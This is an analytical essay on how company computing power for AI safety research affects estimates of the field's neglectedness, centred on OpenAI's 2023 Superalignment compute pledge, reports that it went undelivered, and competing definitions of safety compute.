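# Company computing power for AI safety research as a measure of how neglected the field is

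## Neglectedness and the resources used to measure it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the technical research takes place inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies pay their safety researchers and give them computing power, or compute. Donors and people choosing a career often ask how neglected the field is, meaning how few resources it receives, because an extra dollar or researcher usually does more good in a field that has fewer of them. Published estimates are in dollars and staff and hardly include company compute, although it may be one of the field's larger resources.

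Ranking causes this way comes from philanthropy. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, described the approach in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, a plan for the research arm that later became Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. GiveWell proposed to ask of each cause what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. It wanted causes where "philanthropic funding and presence are unusually low" relative to their importance and tractability (how readily extra effort turns into progress). Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* (2018) lists importance, neglectedness and tractability as separate criteria and describes neglected causes as those that get less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists". Its current statement, *Strategic Cause Selection*, broadens this to donors, businesses and governments, and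 uses tuberculosis as an example. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research funding, or about twelve times as much per death.

Chips that OpenAI assigns to its own safety researchers would not count under the 2013 wording, because they are not philanthropy, but they do count under the current wording. The current wording is better for this purpose because if the easiest research is already done, a new donor can no longer fund it, regardless of who paid for it.

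### From total resources to marginal value

What a donor wants to know is marginal value, the good that one more unit of a resource would do given what others already spend. Neglectedness is a stand-in for it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* shows how the stand-in works. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, splits the good done per extra dollar into three terms that multiply together:

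- scale: the good done by solving a given share of the problem;
- solvability: the share of the problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources;
- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents.

If a field already has R dollars, one more dollar enlarges it by a fraction 1/R, so the third term is 1/R. Marginal value as a whole is proportional to 1/R only if the second term stays constant as the field grows, which requires an assumption about returns.

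The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, argued that in a field made up of many dissimilar problems the benefits B follow the resources R roughly as

B = a log R + c,

where a and c are constants. The reasoning is that the problems differ enormously in cost, and people take the cheap and valuable ones first. He offers drug development as a case that fits: the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level while the money going into finding them grew exponentially. Differentiating the formula gives a marginal value of a/R. Double the resources and the value of the next dollar halves.

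Suppose a field spends $100 million a year and each doubling of that sum would solve another 10 percent of its problem. The first doubling would cost an extra $100 million, the second $200 million, and the third $400 million. A $1 million gift would solve about 0.14 percent of the problem when the field spends $100 million and about 0.07 percent when it spends $200 million.

The same arithmetic shows how much an undercount distorts the estimate. An analyst who records $100 million and overlooks another $100 million that is equally useful will overstate the value of the next dollar by a factor of two. Overlooking $10 million would inflate it by only 10%. The error is proportional to the size of the omission relative to what the analyst counted, so it is worth finding out how large an omission is before worrying about it.

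The 1/R rule is an approximation. Cotton-Barratt notes that returns may be higher than the logarithm predicts very early in a field's life and lower late in its life. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones, though Cotton-Barratt doubts how well a count of contributors tracks progress. If benefits grow with the square root of resources, doubling R cuts marginal value by about 29 percent, rather than the 50 percent the 1/R rule implies. AI safety is a young field, so the 1/R rule may well overstate how much newly discovered resources should lower a donor's estimate of the value of further funding. 80,000 Hours also cautions that low spending is a good sign only if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons,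 since they may have looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

Neglectedness is only a means to an end. Open Philanthropy pairs the three criteria with a second framework, equalizing marginal philanthropic returns, under which a grantmaker shifts money between causes until the last dollar does as much good in one as in another. Counting the resources a cause already has is an easy way to guess how much good the last dollar does there.

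### What compute is

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed for drawing images. Google also makes its own kind of chip. The usual unit of compute is the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. A thousand chips running for a day supply 24,000 GPU-hours, and so do a hundred chips running for ten days.

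Chips of different generations do different amounts of work in an hour. Nvidia's H100 performs about three times as many operations per second as its predecessor, the A100, in the number format commonly used for training. Analysts therefore convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, counting thirty hours on an A100 as about ten hours on an H100. The conversion is rough because memory and the links between chips also affect how fast a job runs.

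An AI company uses its GPU-hours for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model by gradually adjusting its internal numbers as chips process huge quantities of data, and the largest runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Experiments are the many smaller runs in which researchers test methods and compare designs, most of which they discard. Inference, which means running a finished model, uses compute every time a customer sends a request. Training and experiments together make up most of what companies call R&D compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers.

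Safety research falls into more than one of these categories. A team that tests a finished model for dangerous behaviour mostly uses compute to run the model thousands of times. A team that trains small models with deliberate flaws, to see whether its tests can find those flaws, also needs training compute. All of this compute comes from the same machines that the company uses to build and sell products, so other teams can't use the hours given to safety.

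Outsiders can easily miss this kind of compute. When a company lets its safety team use 1,000 chips that it already owns or rents, it makes no grant and hires nobody, and the cost is part of a much larger bill for data centres.

### What the dollar estimates include

80,000 Hours scores neglectedness using a table with columns for annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters. A problem loses two points for every tenfold increase in any of them, so $100 million a year or 1,000 staff gives a score of 6, and $1 billion or 10,000 staff gives a score of 4. If the columns give different scores, the assessor uses the lowest, on the theory that most of the resources are in that column. The table has no column for compute, so to count a company's safety compute, an assessor would have to estimate its value in dollars and add it to annual spending.

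When scoring neglectedness, 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort, meaning work by people who are consciously trying to solve the problem. It accounts for indirect effort under solvability instead. GPU-hours used by a safety team are clearly direct effort, but computing power used to train a commercial model to follow instructions more reliably is harder to classify.

Most estimates of AI safety spending began with grants. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) measured the field by its funding, while warning that other measures might matter more. A fuller successor, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, cites that early work's estimate that total spending was about $9 million in 2017. It then adds up the grants listed in the main funders' databases. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety,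 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The overview states that its main chart leaves out spending by industry laboratories. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders, likewise tabulates their grantmaking and staff.

The overview separately estimates the companies' spending as what it would cost to run each company's safety team as a nonprofit. The author guesses the size of the team, multiplies by a typical salary, and then roughly doubles the result to cover everything else, grouping compute with office space, travel and events. The doubling is based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where total expenses were 1.6 times wages, and Redwood Research, where they were 3.3 times wages. For DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm,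 Conjecture, the model gives $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

The estimate includes in-house compute only indirectly, as part of the total cost per researcher. For OpenAI, the author assumes a total cost of $600,000 per person, including a salary of $290,000, and puts payroll taxes and benefits at about 30 percent of salary. That leaves some $220,000 a year for each researcher's desk, travel, events and compute combined. The same calculation leaves about $140,000 at DeepMind and $130,000 at Anthropic. The author assumes OpenAI's safety team has between five and twenty people, so the whole allowance is between $1.1 million and $4.5 million a year, and compute is only part of that. When the estimate was made, OpenAI had already promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research. The author concedes that the company figure is probably too low because firms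 like OpenAI are likely to spend much more on compute than nonprofits do.

That concession is often lost when the number is cited elsewhere. A tally posted with the *Overview* lists "AI labs" at $30 million of the field's $189 million total, or about 16 percent, with a note that it does not account for uncertainty. A reader who accepts the total is also accepting a nonprofit's compute budget as an estimate of a frontier company's.

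### What the headcounts include

Counting people avoids the pricing problem but leaves out compute. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the staff at each. The technical list includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 on a Meta team. These 90 people make up roughly one in seven of the technical total.

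Readers objected that the method counts people at organisations known for AI safety, and so misses university researchers and others who do the same work under another name. The author agreed. One reader also noted that the method overcounts in some cases, because some of the broader institutes on the list spend only a fraction of their time on the subject. But even a perfect version of this table would count a researcher with a laptop the same as a researcher with a thousand chips.

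A March 2026 count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, used a wider definition of safety work. Parmy Olson turned to the firm for her Bloomberg Opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), reprinted in Mint, after the leading laboratories declined to tell her how many people they employ on safety. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It estimated that the four companies employ more than 11,000 people in total, which puts the safety share at a little over 3 percent.

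Glass.ai defined safety broadly. It looked for people working on product security, on preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health, or on whether AI systems share human values. It included staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary safety fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Olson acknowledges that the search probably also missed relevant staff.

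OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her the numbers were too low; xAI did not reply. Anthropic, where Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff, gave the most specific objection. It said that safety work runs through all its key teams and that the figure "materially understates" how many people reduce risks from advanced AI as their day job. This is plausible, since an engineer who builds the systems on which safety tests run may never use the word "safety" in a public profile. But none of the three companies gave its own figure, so the size of the undercount is unknown. If the true total were three times what Glass.ai found, safety staff would make up only about a tenth of the workforce.

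*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. Glass.ai counted 119 some months later, and Anthropic says even that is well below the true number. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from disagreement over which roles qualify as safety work. A count of safety compute would run into similar disagreement over which computing workloads qualify.

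Olson writes that the real measure of a company's commitment is where it puts its money, but she counts people for lack of anything better. One of her own examples shows the weakness of counting people. A core team of about a dozen, in a company of some 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which led to a Nobel prize. Olson uses this as an example of a small effort that got a lot of publicity, but it also shows how much a dozen people can do with a large company's computers.

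Two safety teams of twenty people on the same salaries look identical in all of these headcounts and nearly identical in the dollar estimates, even if one has fifty chips and the other has five thousand. How much this omission matters to donors depends on the value of the missing compute. If it is worth a tenth of what the estimates already count, donors can ignore it. If it is worth as much as everything already counted, then under the 1/R rule they are overvaluing their next dollar by a factor of two.

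## What OpenAI pledged in 2023 and what its team received

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. If it had delivered that share, company compute would have been among the largest resources in AI safety, and estimates of the field's resources that left it out would have been far too low. By late May 2024 the team at the centre of the work no longer existed, and people familiar with it had told a reporter that it received only a small part of what the company promised. The size of the shortfall depends on how the promise is interpreted, and OpenAI worded it so loosely that people's interpretations of the total differ by a factor of forty.

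### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, an announcement published on 5 July 2023 by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The two were to lead a new Superalignment team. Companies train chatbots partly by having people compare a model's answers, then training the model towards the answers they prefer. Sutskever and Leike argued that this would stop working once models were much smarter than the people judging them. Their four-year plan was to build an automated alignment researcher (an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person), test whether they could trust it, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

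In 2023, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment.

OpenAI based its pledge on the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so compute it bought in 2024 or later would not add to that base. Secured compute includes chips that a company has contracted for as well as those already running, so the base may have been larger than the fleet OpenAI was using that summer. The announcement gives no figure for it.

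Many readers missed that the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured to date. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI would give 20 percent of the compute it "has secured over the next four years", under a headline about a fifth of the company's computing power. That sounds like a fifth of everything OpenAI would acquire until 2027. Leike used a similar shorthand on Twitter, where he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

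The announcement is also less clear than most later accounts about who would get the compute. In the opening lines, OpenAI mentions the new team and the 20 percent in one sentence and assigns the compute to "this effort", which most people would take to mean the team. Later, it assigns the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, calls the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects "many teams to contribute", including by scaling up new methods for deployment. If another OpenAI team had used 5 percent of the 2023 fleet to scale up one of those methods, the company could fairly have counted that toward the 20 percent.

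OpenAI could not have counted all its safety work toward the 20 percent, though. It described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. A system that blocks abusive requests to ChatGPT would fall under those existing efforts, so by the wording of the 2023 pledge, the compute it uses should not come out of the 20 percent.

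People also confuse the compute OpenAI promised, the compute it budgeted and the compute its researchers used. The promise was a total, due over four years. A budget is what managers assign to a team for a set period, which at OpenAI is a quarter. Use is the number of GPU-hours the team's jobs run. Suppose a company promises a team 1,000 chips but budgets 200 for the coming quarter, and the team keeps those 200 busy two-thirds of the time. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so the team uses about 292,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying the promised 1,000 chips by the hours in a quarter gives 2.19 million GPU-hours, which is 7.5 times what the team used.

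Estimating how neglected AI safety research is requires knowing how much compute researchers used. But OpenAI's public statements are about the compute it promised, and former staff have mostly described budgets.

### What people close to the team reported

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and explained why in a series of posts on X. Fortune (2024) reported that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He thought that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months, that it was "sometimes" struggling for compute, and that the research was getting harder and harder to do.

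This is the best evidence on the subject from a named person with direct knowledge, but it is quite limited. Leike gave no percentage and did not mention the pledge in those sentences, and a team with ambitious enough plans can struggle for compute even if it receives a lot.

The claim that OpenAI missed the 20 percent comes from a report published four days after his resignation. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. The Superalignment team, which had about 25 members at the end, got its chips through the same quarterly budget process as everyone else. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. The sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests,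 even though the team's total compute never came close to 20 percent. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20 percent. The team did not know whether it was supposed to get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. But all the sources agreed that the team never had close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Their statement is more careful than most of the later coverage because it measures the team's share against the right total.

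The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources differed about the timing of the shortage. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff revolted, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after this, and Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough standing in the company to argue for its chips. One source disputed this and said the shortage had existed from the start.

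Both accounts can be true, since a shortage can exist in July and get worse in December, but they suggest different explanations. If the main trouble started in November, the team suffered from a fight over who ran the company, and a pledge made in good faith failed when its sponsor lost power. If the team was short from its first weeks, OpenAI probably never planned for the pledge. Leike's phrase about the past few months fits the majority's account. The lack of an agreed formula fits the dissenter's, since a company that meant to hand over a fifth of its chips would presumably have worked out how many that was.

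Kahn's report is good evidence that the team got far less than 20 percent, although it relies on six anonymous sources. The sources agreed on the main point, described a specific process that OpenAI could have denied, and named the people who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The sources also had reason to stay anonymous, since some feared for their jobs and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. (Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it.) However, the sources may well have sympathised with a team that had just lost an argument over resources. Kahn also cites no budget document and gives no figure for what the team received, so his report doesn't show whether the true share was 10 percent or 1 percent.

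### The figure of 1 to 2 percent

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker* that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it estimated its actual resources at "between one and two per cent of the company's compute". A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

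The estimate of 1 or 2 percent may not be comparable with the 20 percent OpenAI announced, although it has since circulated as if OpenAI had promised one and delivered the other. The 20 percent was a share of the compute secured by July 2023. "The company's compute" could mean that same compute, all the compute OpenAI had at whatever date the four had in mind, or only the part open to researchers. The quoted passage does not specify which, or what period the estimate covers. Farrow and Marantz also write that OpenAI had pledged the compute to the team, which is how the announcement is popularly read, but its main paragraph does not say this.

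If the remark about old chips is accurate, the team's real share could be smaller. In a fleet with equal numbers of H100s and slower A100s, for example, a safety team given 2 percent of the chips, all of them A100s, would have only 1 percent of the processing capacity. Nobody has reported whether the four sources were counting chips or capacity.

Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. In the passage as thezvi quotes it, the denial directly follows the sentence about hardware and does not clearly extend to the 1 to 2 percent.

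Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati about the shortage and that she told him to stop pressing, because the commitment had never been realistic. If the exchange took place as described, it is more damaging than the percentage, since it would mean that a senior executive thought OpenAI had never been able to honour the pledge. In the quoted passage, they name no source for the exchange, although Leike says on the record elsewhere in the passage that creating the team was "a pretty effective retention tool".

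The *New Yorker* article can't be treated as independent confirmation of Kahn's report, because the four people may be among his six. Both groups also come from a team of a couple of dozen and its immediate neighbours, and would have heard the same internal complaints. The later article adds a number and is better documented overall, but it attributes the number to people and not to any of the documents.

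According to the same passage, the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Spread over four years, that is more than $250 million a year, compared with the $189 million that the tally posted with *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gave for the entire field. If OpenAI had delivered compute at the full pledged rate, it would have more than doubled that total, while a tenth of that rate would have added about 13 percent.

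### How a fixed pledge shrinks as the fleet grows

OpenAI has since released figures that allow a rough estimate of the compute it pledged. They measure capacity by the electrical power its data centres can draw. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 40 megawatts. This only approximates the pledge, because capacity during 2023 is not the same as compute owned or contracted for by that July. As OpenAI grew, those 40 megawatts fell from 20 percent of its capacity in 2023 to just under 7 percent in 2024 and about 2 percent of the capacity projected for 2025.

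The decline is steeper when measured in processing capacity, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year over 2024 and 2025 while its power capacity tripled.

If the fleet secured by July 2023 counts as 1 unit and triples each year, the company has 1, 3, 9 and 27 units in the four years of the pledge. The table uses these figures to show the share of each year's fleet that the pledge would take up under each of the three schedules Kahn's source described.

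| Schedule, as a share of the July 2023 fleet | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Even on the most demanding of these schedules, OpenAI could keep its full promise while giving superintelligence alignment less than 1 percent of its compute by the fourth year (0.2 divided by 27). At 5 percent a year, the share would be about 0.2 percent. If compute grows fourfold a year, Epoch AI's figure, rather than threefold, the two shares fall to 0.3 percent and less than 0.1 percent.

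The totals also differ. Giving 20 percent of the July 2023 fleet every year adds up to 0.8 units over the four years, while the other two schedules each add up to 0.2. A reader of the *South China Morning Post* would have expected a fifth of everything, or 8 of the 40 units, which is forty times the smaller total. Someone who took 20 percent of OpenAI's projected 2025 capacity would get 380 megawatts for AI safety, but the pledge came to about 40 megawatts on its most demanding schedule and 10 at 5 percent a year.

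The meaning of the *New Yorker* figure also depends on which fleet its four sources had in mind. If OpenAI's fleet tripled each year, by mid-May 2024 it would have been about two and a half times its size the previous July. If the sources meant 1 to 2 percent of the later fleet, the team had the equivalent of 2.5 to 5 percent of the July 2023 fleet. That is far below 20 percent, which is consistent with what Kahn's sources told him. But the top of the range matches the schedule of 5 percent a year, even though it covers only one team and OpenAI had said that many would contribute. If the sources instead meant 1 to 2 percent of the July 2023 fleet, the team was receiving less than half of what even that schedule required.

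OpenAI might have argued in its defence that 25 people could not have used a fifth of the fleet. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws somewhat more than a kilowatt, so 40 megawatts would run roughly 30,000 of them, or more than 1,000 per team member. It is hard to see how the team would have used so many in its first year, and OpenAI said in its announcement that it expected to need the most compute after the automated researcher existed. This is a reasonable argument for starting well below 20 percent. But if Kahn's sources are right that managers routinely refused the team's requests for compute, it doesn't explain those refusals, because a team that couldn't use its allocation would have had no need to ask for more.

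### OpenAI's replies

In May 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's posts, thanking him for his work and outlining their approach to safety. According to Kahn, they put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then developing than on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. OpenAI had pledged the 20 percent to safety research for future models.

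Two months later, five US senators asked OpenAI about the pledge. The first question in their letter of 22 July 2024 was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. The senators cited both the announcement and Kahn's report in a footnote, but their wording left out the July 2023 base and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. They also asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a number.

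Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to US lawmakers on 31 July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarises his letter as a promise to keep allocating 20 percent of the company's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon's own wording was closer to the original pledge in one respect, since he referred to computing resources that OpenAI "had secured". He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company, not for a specific team. He gave no figure for what any safety team had received.

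The next day Altman posted that, as OpenAI had said the previous July, it was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Safety Updates* reproduces the post.

This was not quite what OpenAI had announced in July 2023. Altman and Kwon were right that the announcement did not reserve the compute for one team, but it did limit its use to one problem and treated the safety of current products as separate work. By August 2024 the purpose had widened to safety in general. Altman's post also left out the four-year term and the fact that the pledge was a fifth of the July 2023 fleet. Someone who read only the post would think that OpenAI was giving safety a fifth of its current fleet, which by then was two or three times as much compute. Altman was thus claiming credit for a larger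 commitment than OpenAI had made, while allowing a much wider range of work to count towards it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* contrasts Altman's post with a claim, which it attributes to Leike, that OpenAI had broken the commitment. Kahn's anonymous sources made that claim, but it does not appear in Leike's posts as Kahn and Fortune quote them.

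No sworn figure for the Superalignment team's share of computing power is publicly known, even though OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Elon Musk, one of its founders, had sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Sutskever was among the witnesses, and Musk's lawyers cited testimony by Murati, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both should know roughly what the team received, but the case was about OpenAI's mission and Altman's honesty, so nobody needed to establish how many chips one research team had. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. That outcome does not settle whether OpenAI kept its promise on compute.

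### Judging a four-year promise after ten months

The pledge's four years run until July 2027. A little over ten months had passed when Kahn reported that OpenAI had never delivered. If the pledge allowed most of the compute to arrive in the final year, OpenAI owed almost nothing at that point, and it may have been unfair to call the pledge unmet.

If the pledge meant 20 percent every year, OpenAI plainly broke it, provided that other teams were not making up the difference. All of Kahn's sources put the team far below that level, and the *New Yorker* figure is consistent with their accounts whichever denominator is used. OpenAI has never responded with a figure of its own, or claimed that other teams were using large amounts of compute for superintelligence alignment in those months. If the pledge meant 5 percent a year, the evidence is too vague to show whether OpenAI kept it.

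A better argument for judging the pledge before its deadline is that OpenAI dissolved the team it had called its chief research bet and reassigned the remaining members. According to Kahn's source, the team had never been given a timetable, so nobody could point to a later quarter in which the missing compute would arrive. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Even if the company had then released the full 20 percent, far fewer people would have been there to use it for its original purpose.

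This argument shows that OpenAI had dropped the plan behind the pledge, but not that the company will fail to supply the compute by 2027. Kwon and Altman both said after the team's end that the commitment stood. OpenAI made the promise in public, its leading alignment researcher complained of a lack of compute when he resigned, and the company has not published what it delivered. Unnamed people in two separate reports said the team's share was far below 20 percent, and there are enough of them that this is very probably true. The range of 1 to 2 percent comes from four of them and has no stated denominator. An analyst who needs a figure for the team's compute in its ten months could use 1 to 5 percent of OpenAI's July 2023 fleet as an informed guess, since that range covers both of the likelier denominators.

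OpenAI could still meet the literal terms of the pledge with very little of its compute. If it owes 20 percent of one year's output from the July 2023 fleet, a fleet 27 times as large could supply that in under three days. If it owes 20 percent every year for four years, the total would take about eleven days. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI did shift resources towards safety in August 2026, when it paused some of its training. Under Altman's 2024 wording, the company may not need to shift any resources to meet the pledge, because a company of its size could easily be spending a few days' worth of compute a year already on work it can describe as safety.

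## What counts as safety compute

Altman's 2024 post did not say which work he would count as safety, and Kahn's sources were talking only about one team's chips. Safety compute has no standard definition, so both could be right by their own count. A company can also report a safety share several times larger by changing the definition, without changing what any of its chips are used for.

### Three rules for drawing the line

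The simplest approach, the team rule, is to count whatever compute a designated safety team uses. This is easy because companies generally know which team runs each computing job, but the result depends on how the company organises its teams. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and reassigned its members, that team's compute fell to zero under this rule, even if some of them continued the same experiments elsewhere. The rule would also undercount safety compute at Anthropic, which says that safety work runs through all its key teams, and overcount it at a company that moved its customer-support engineers into a department with "safety" in its name.

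The purpose rule classifies work by its main aim, regardless of who does it. IFP, a think tank, uses this kind of rule in a proposal for what companies should do if automated AI research becomes dangerous. They would move resources from the risky activities to permitted ones, including research meant to make further automation safer. Anthropic seems to have used a similar rule when it estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what the company treats as safety work. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. The need for a tie-break points to a weakness in the rule, which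 is that much work has two aims and the company doing it decides which is the main one.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify compute as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also makes models safer. They want to slow AI development by limiting how much compute companies spend on capabilities, with logs and audits to check compliance. Such a limit would fail if companies could relabel capabilities work as safety work, so they count doubtful cases as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also much rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but they reject it, partly because they think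 companies should be free to spend the rest of their compute on safety. They also stress that their definition is not a perfect measure of whether an activity ends up improving capabilities.

The effects rule is less strict than the word "any" suggests. Dean and Larsen define non-capabilities research as work with "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and they concede that the exact line matters little as long as it excludes work with large effects. A project that saves one engineer an afternoon has only a minimal positive effect on capabilities. They must intend the lenient reading, because almost no project would qualify under the literal one.

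There are two reasons not to use the effects rule unchanged to estimate neglectedness. First, the compute left after removing capabilities work also includes serving customers and, in Westover and Sheffield's scheme, some product development, so an analyst would still have to pick out the safety work by its purpose. Second, a donor has no general reason to share a regulator's preference for one direction of error. If a regulator wrongly labels a safety project as capabilities work, the company loses some freedom and AI progress slows a little more than planned. If a donor's adviser makes the same mistake, the field looks more neglected than it is and the donor overvalues the next dollar. The opposite mistake would make the donor undervalue it.

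### The hard cases

Training from human feedback is the most contentious case. Companies usually do it with a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to get models to do what people want, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. In the online discussion *How to talk about reasons why AGI might not be near*, one writer guessed that this research removed an obstacle to commercialisation and caused a huge rise in AI investment. Another participant disagreed about human feedback in particular. Companies could also have made passable chatbots by training on example answers that people wrote. But even a much smaller effect would make the method count as capabilities work under the effects rule.

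The definition of safety compute probably affects more compute than it used to. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, puts pre-training (the initial training on huge quantities of text) at 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Reward models and other later stages can now use significant compute and add significantly to what models can do. Under the purpose rule, it makes sense to count only some of this work as safety research. Researchers who test whether human feedback still works on models that know more than the people judging them are doing safety research, but a company that trains a commercial model on feedback is mainly finishing a product.

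Tests for dangerous capabilities check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Their purpose is plainly safety, but testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and others can copy their methods. *Request stop advancing AI capabilities*, another online discussion, gives the example of ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR. OpenAI's published report on GPT-4 described the group's work, which may have given ideas to the makers of AutoGPT, a program that lets a model work through a long task by itself. The participant who raised the case thought this had sped up progress by a few weeks at most, since others were already building similar tools. Even a speed-up that small is a positive effect on capabilities, so the literal effects rule would exclude the tests, while the lenient one would probably admit them.

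Classifiers that screen for misuse are easier to categorize. They are usually smaller models that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Blocking a request for a nerve-agent recipe doesn't make the main model more capable, and Dean and Larsen give these classifiers their own category, outside capabilities research. The team rule might exclude them, because a product or security team may run them. Under the purpose rule, they count as safety in a broad sense but not as alignment research.

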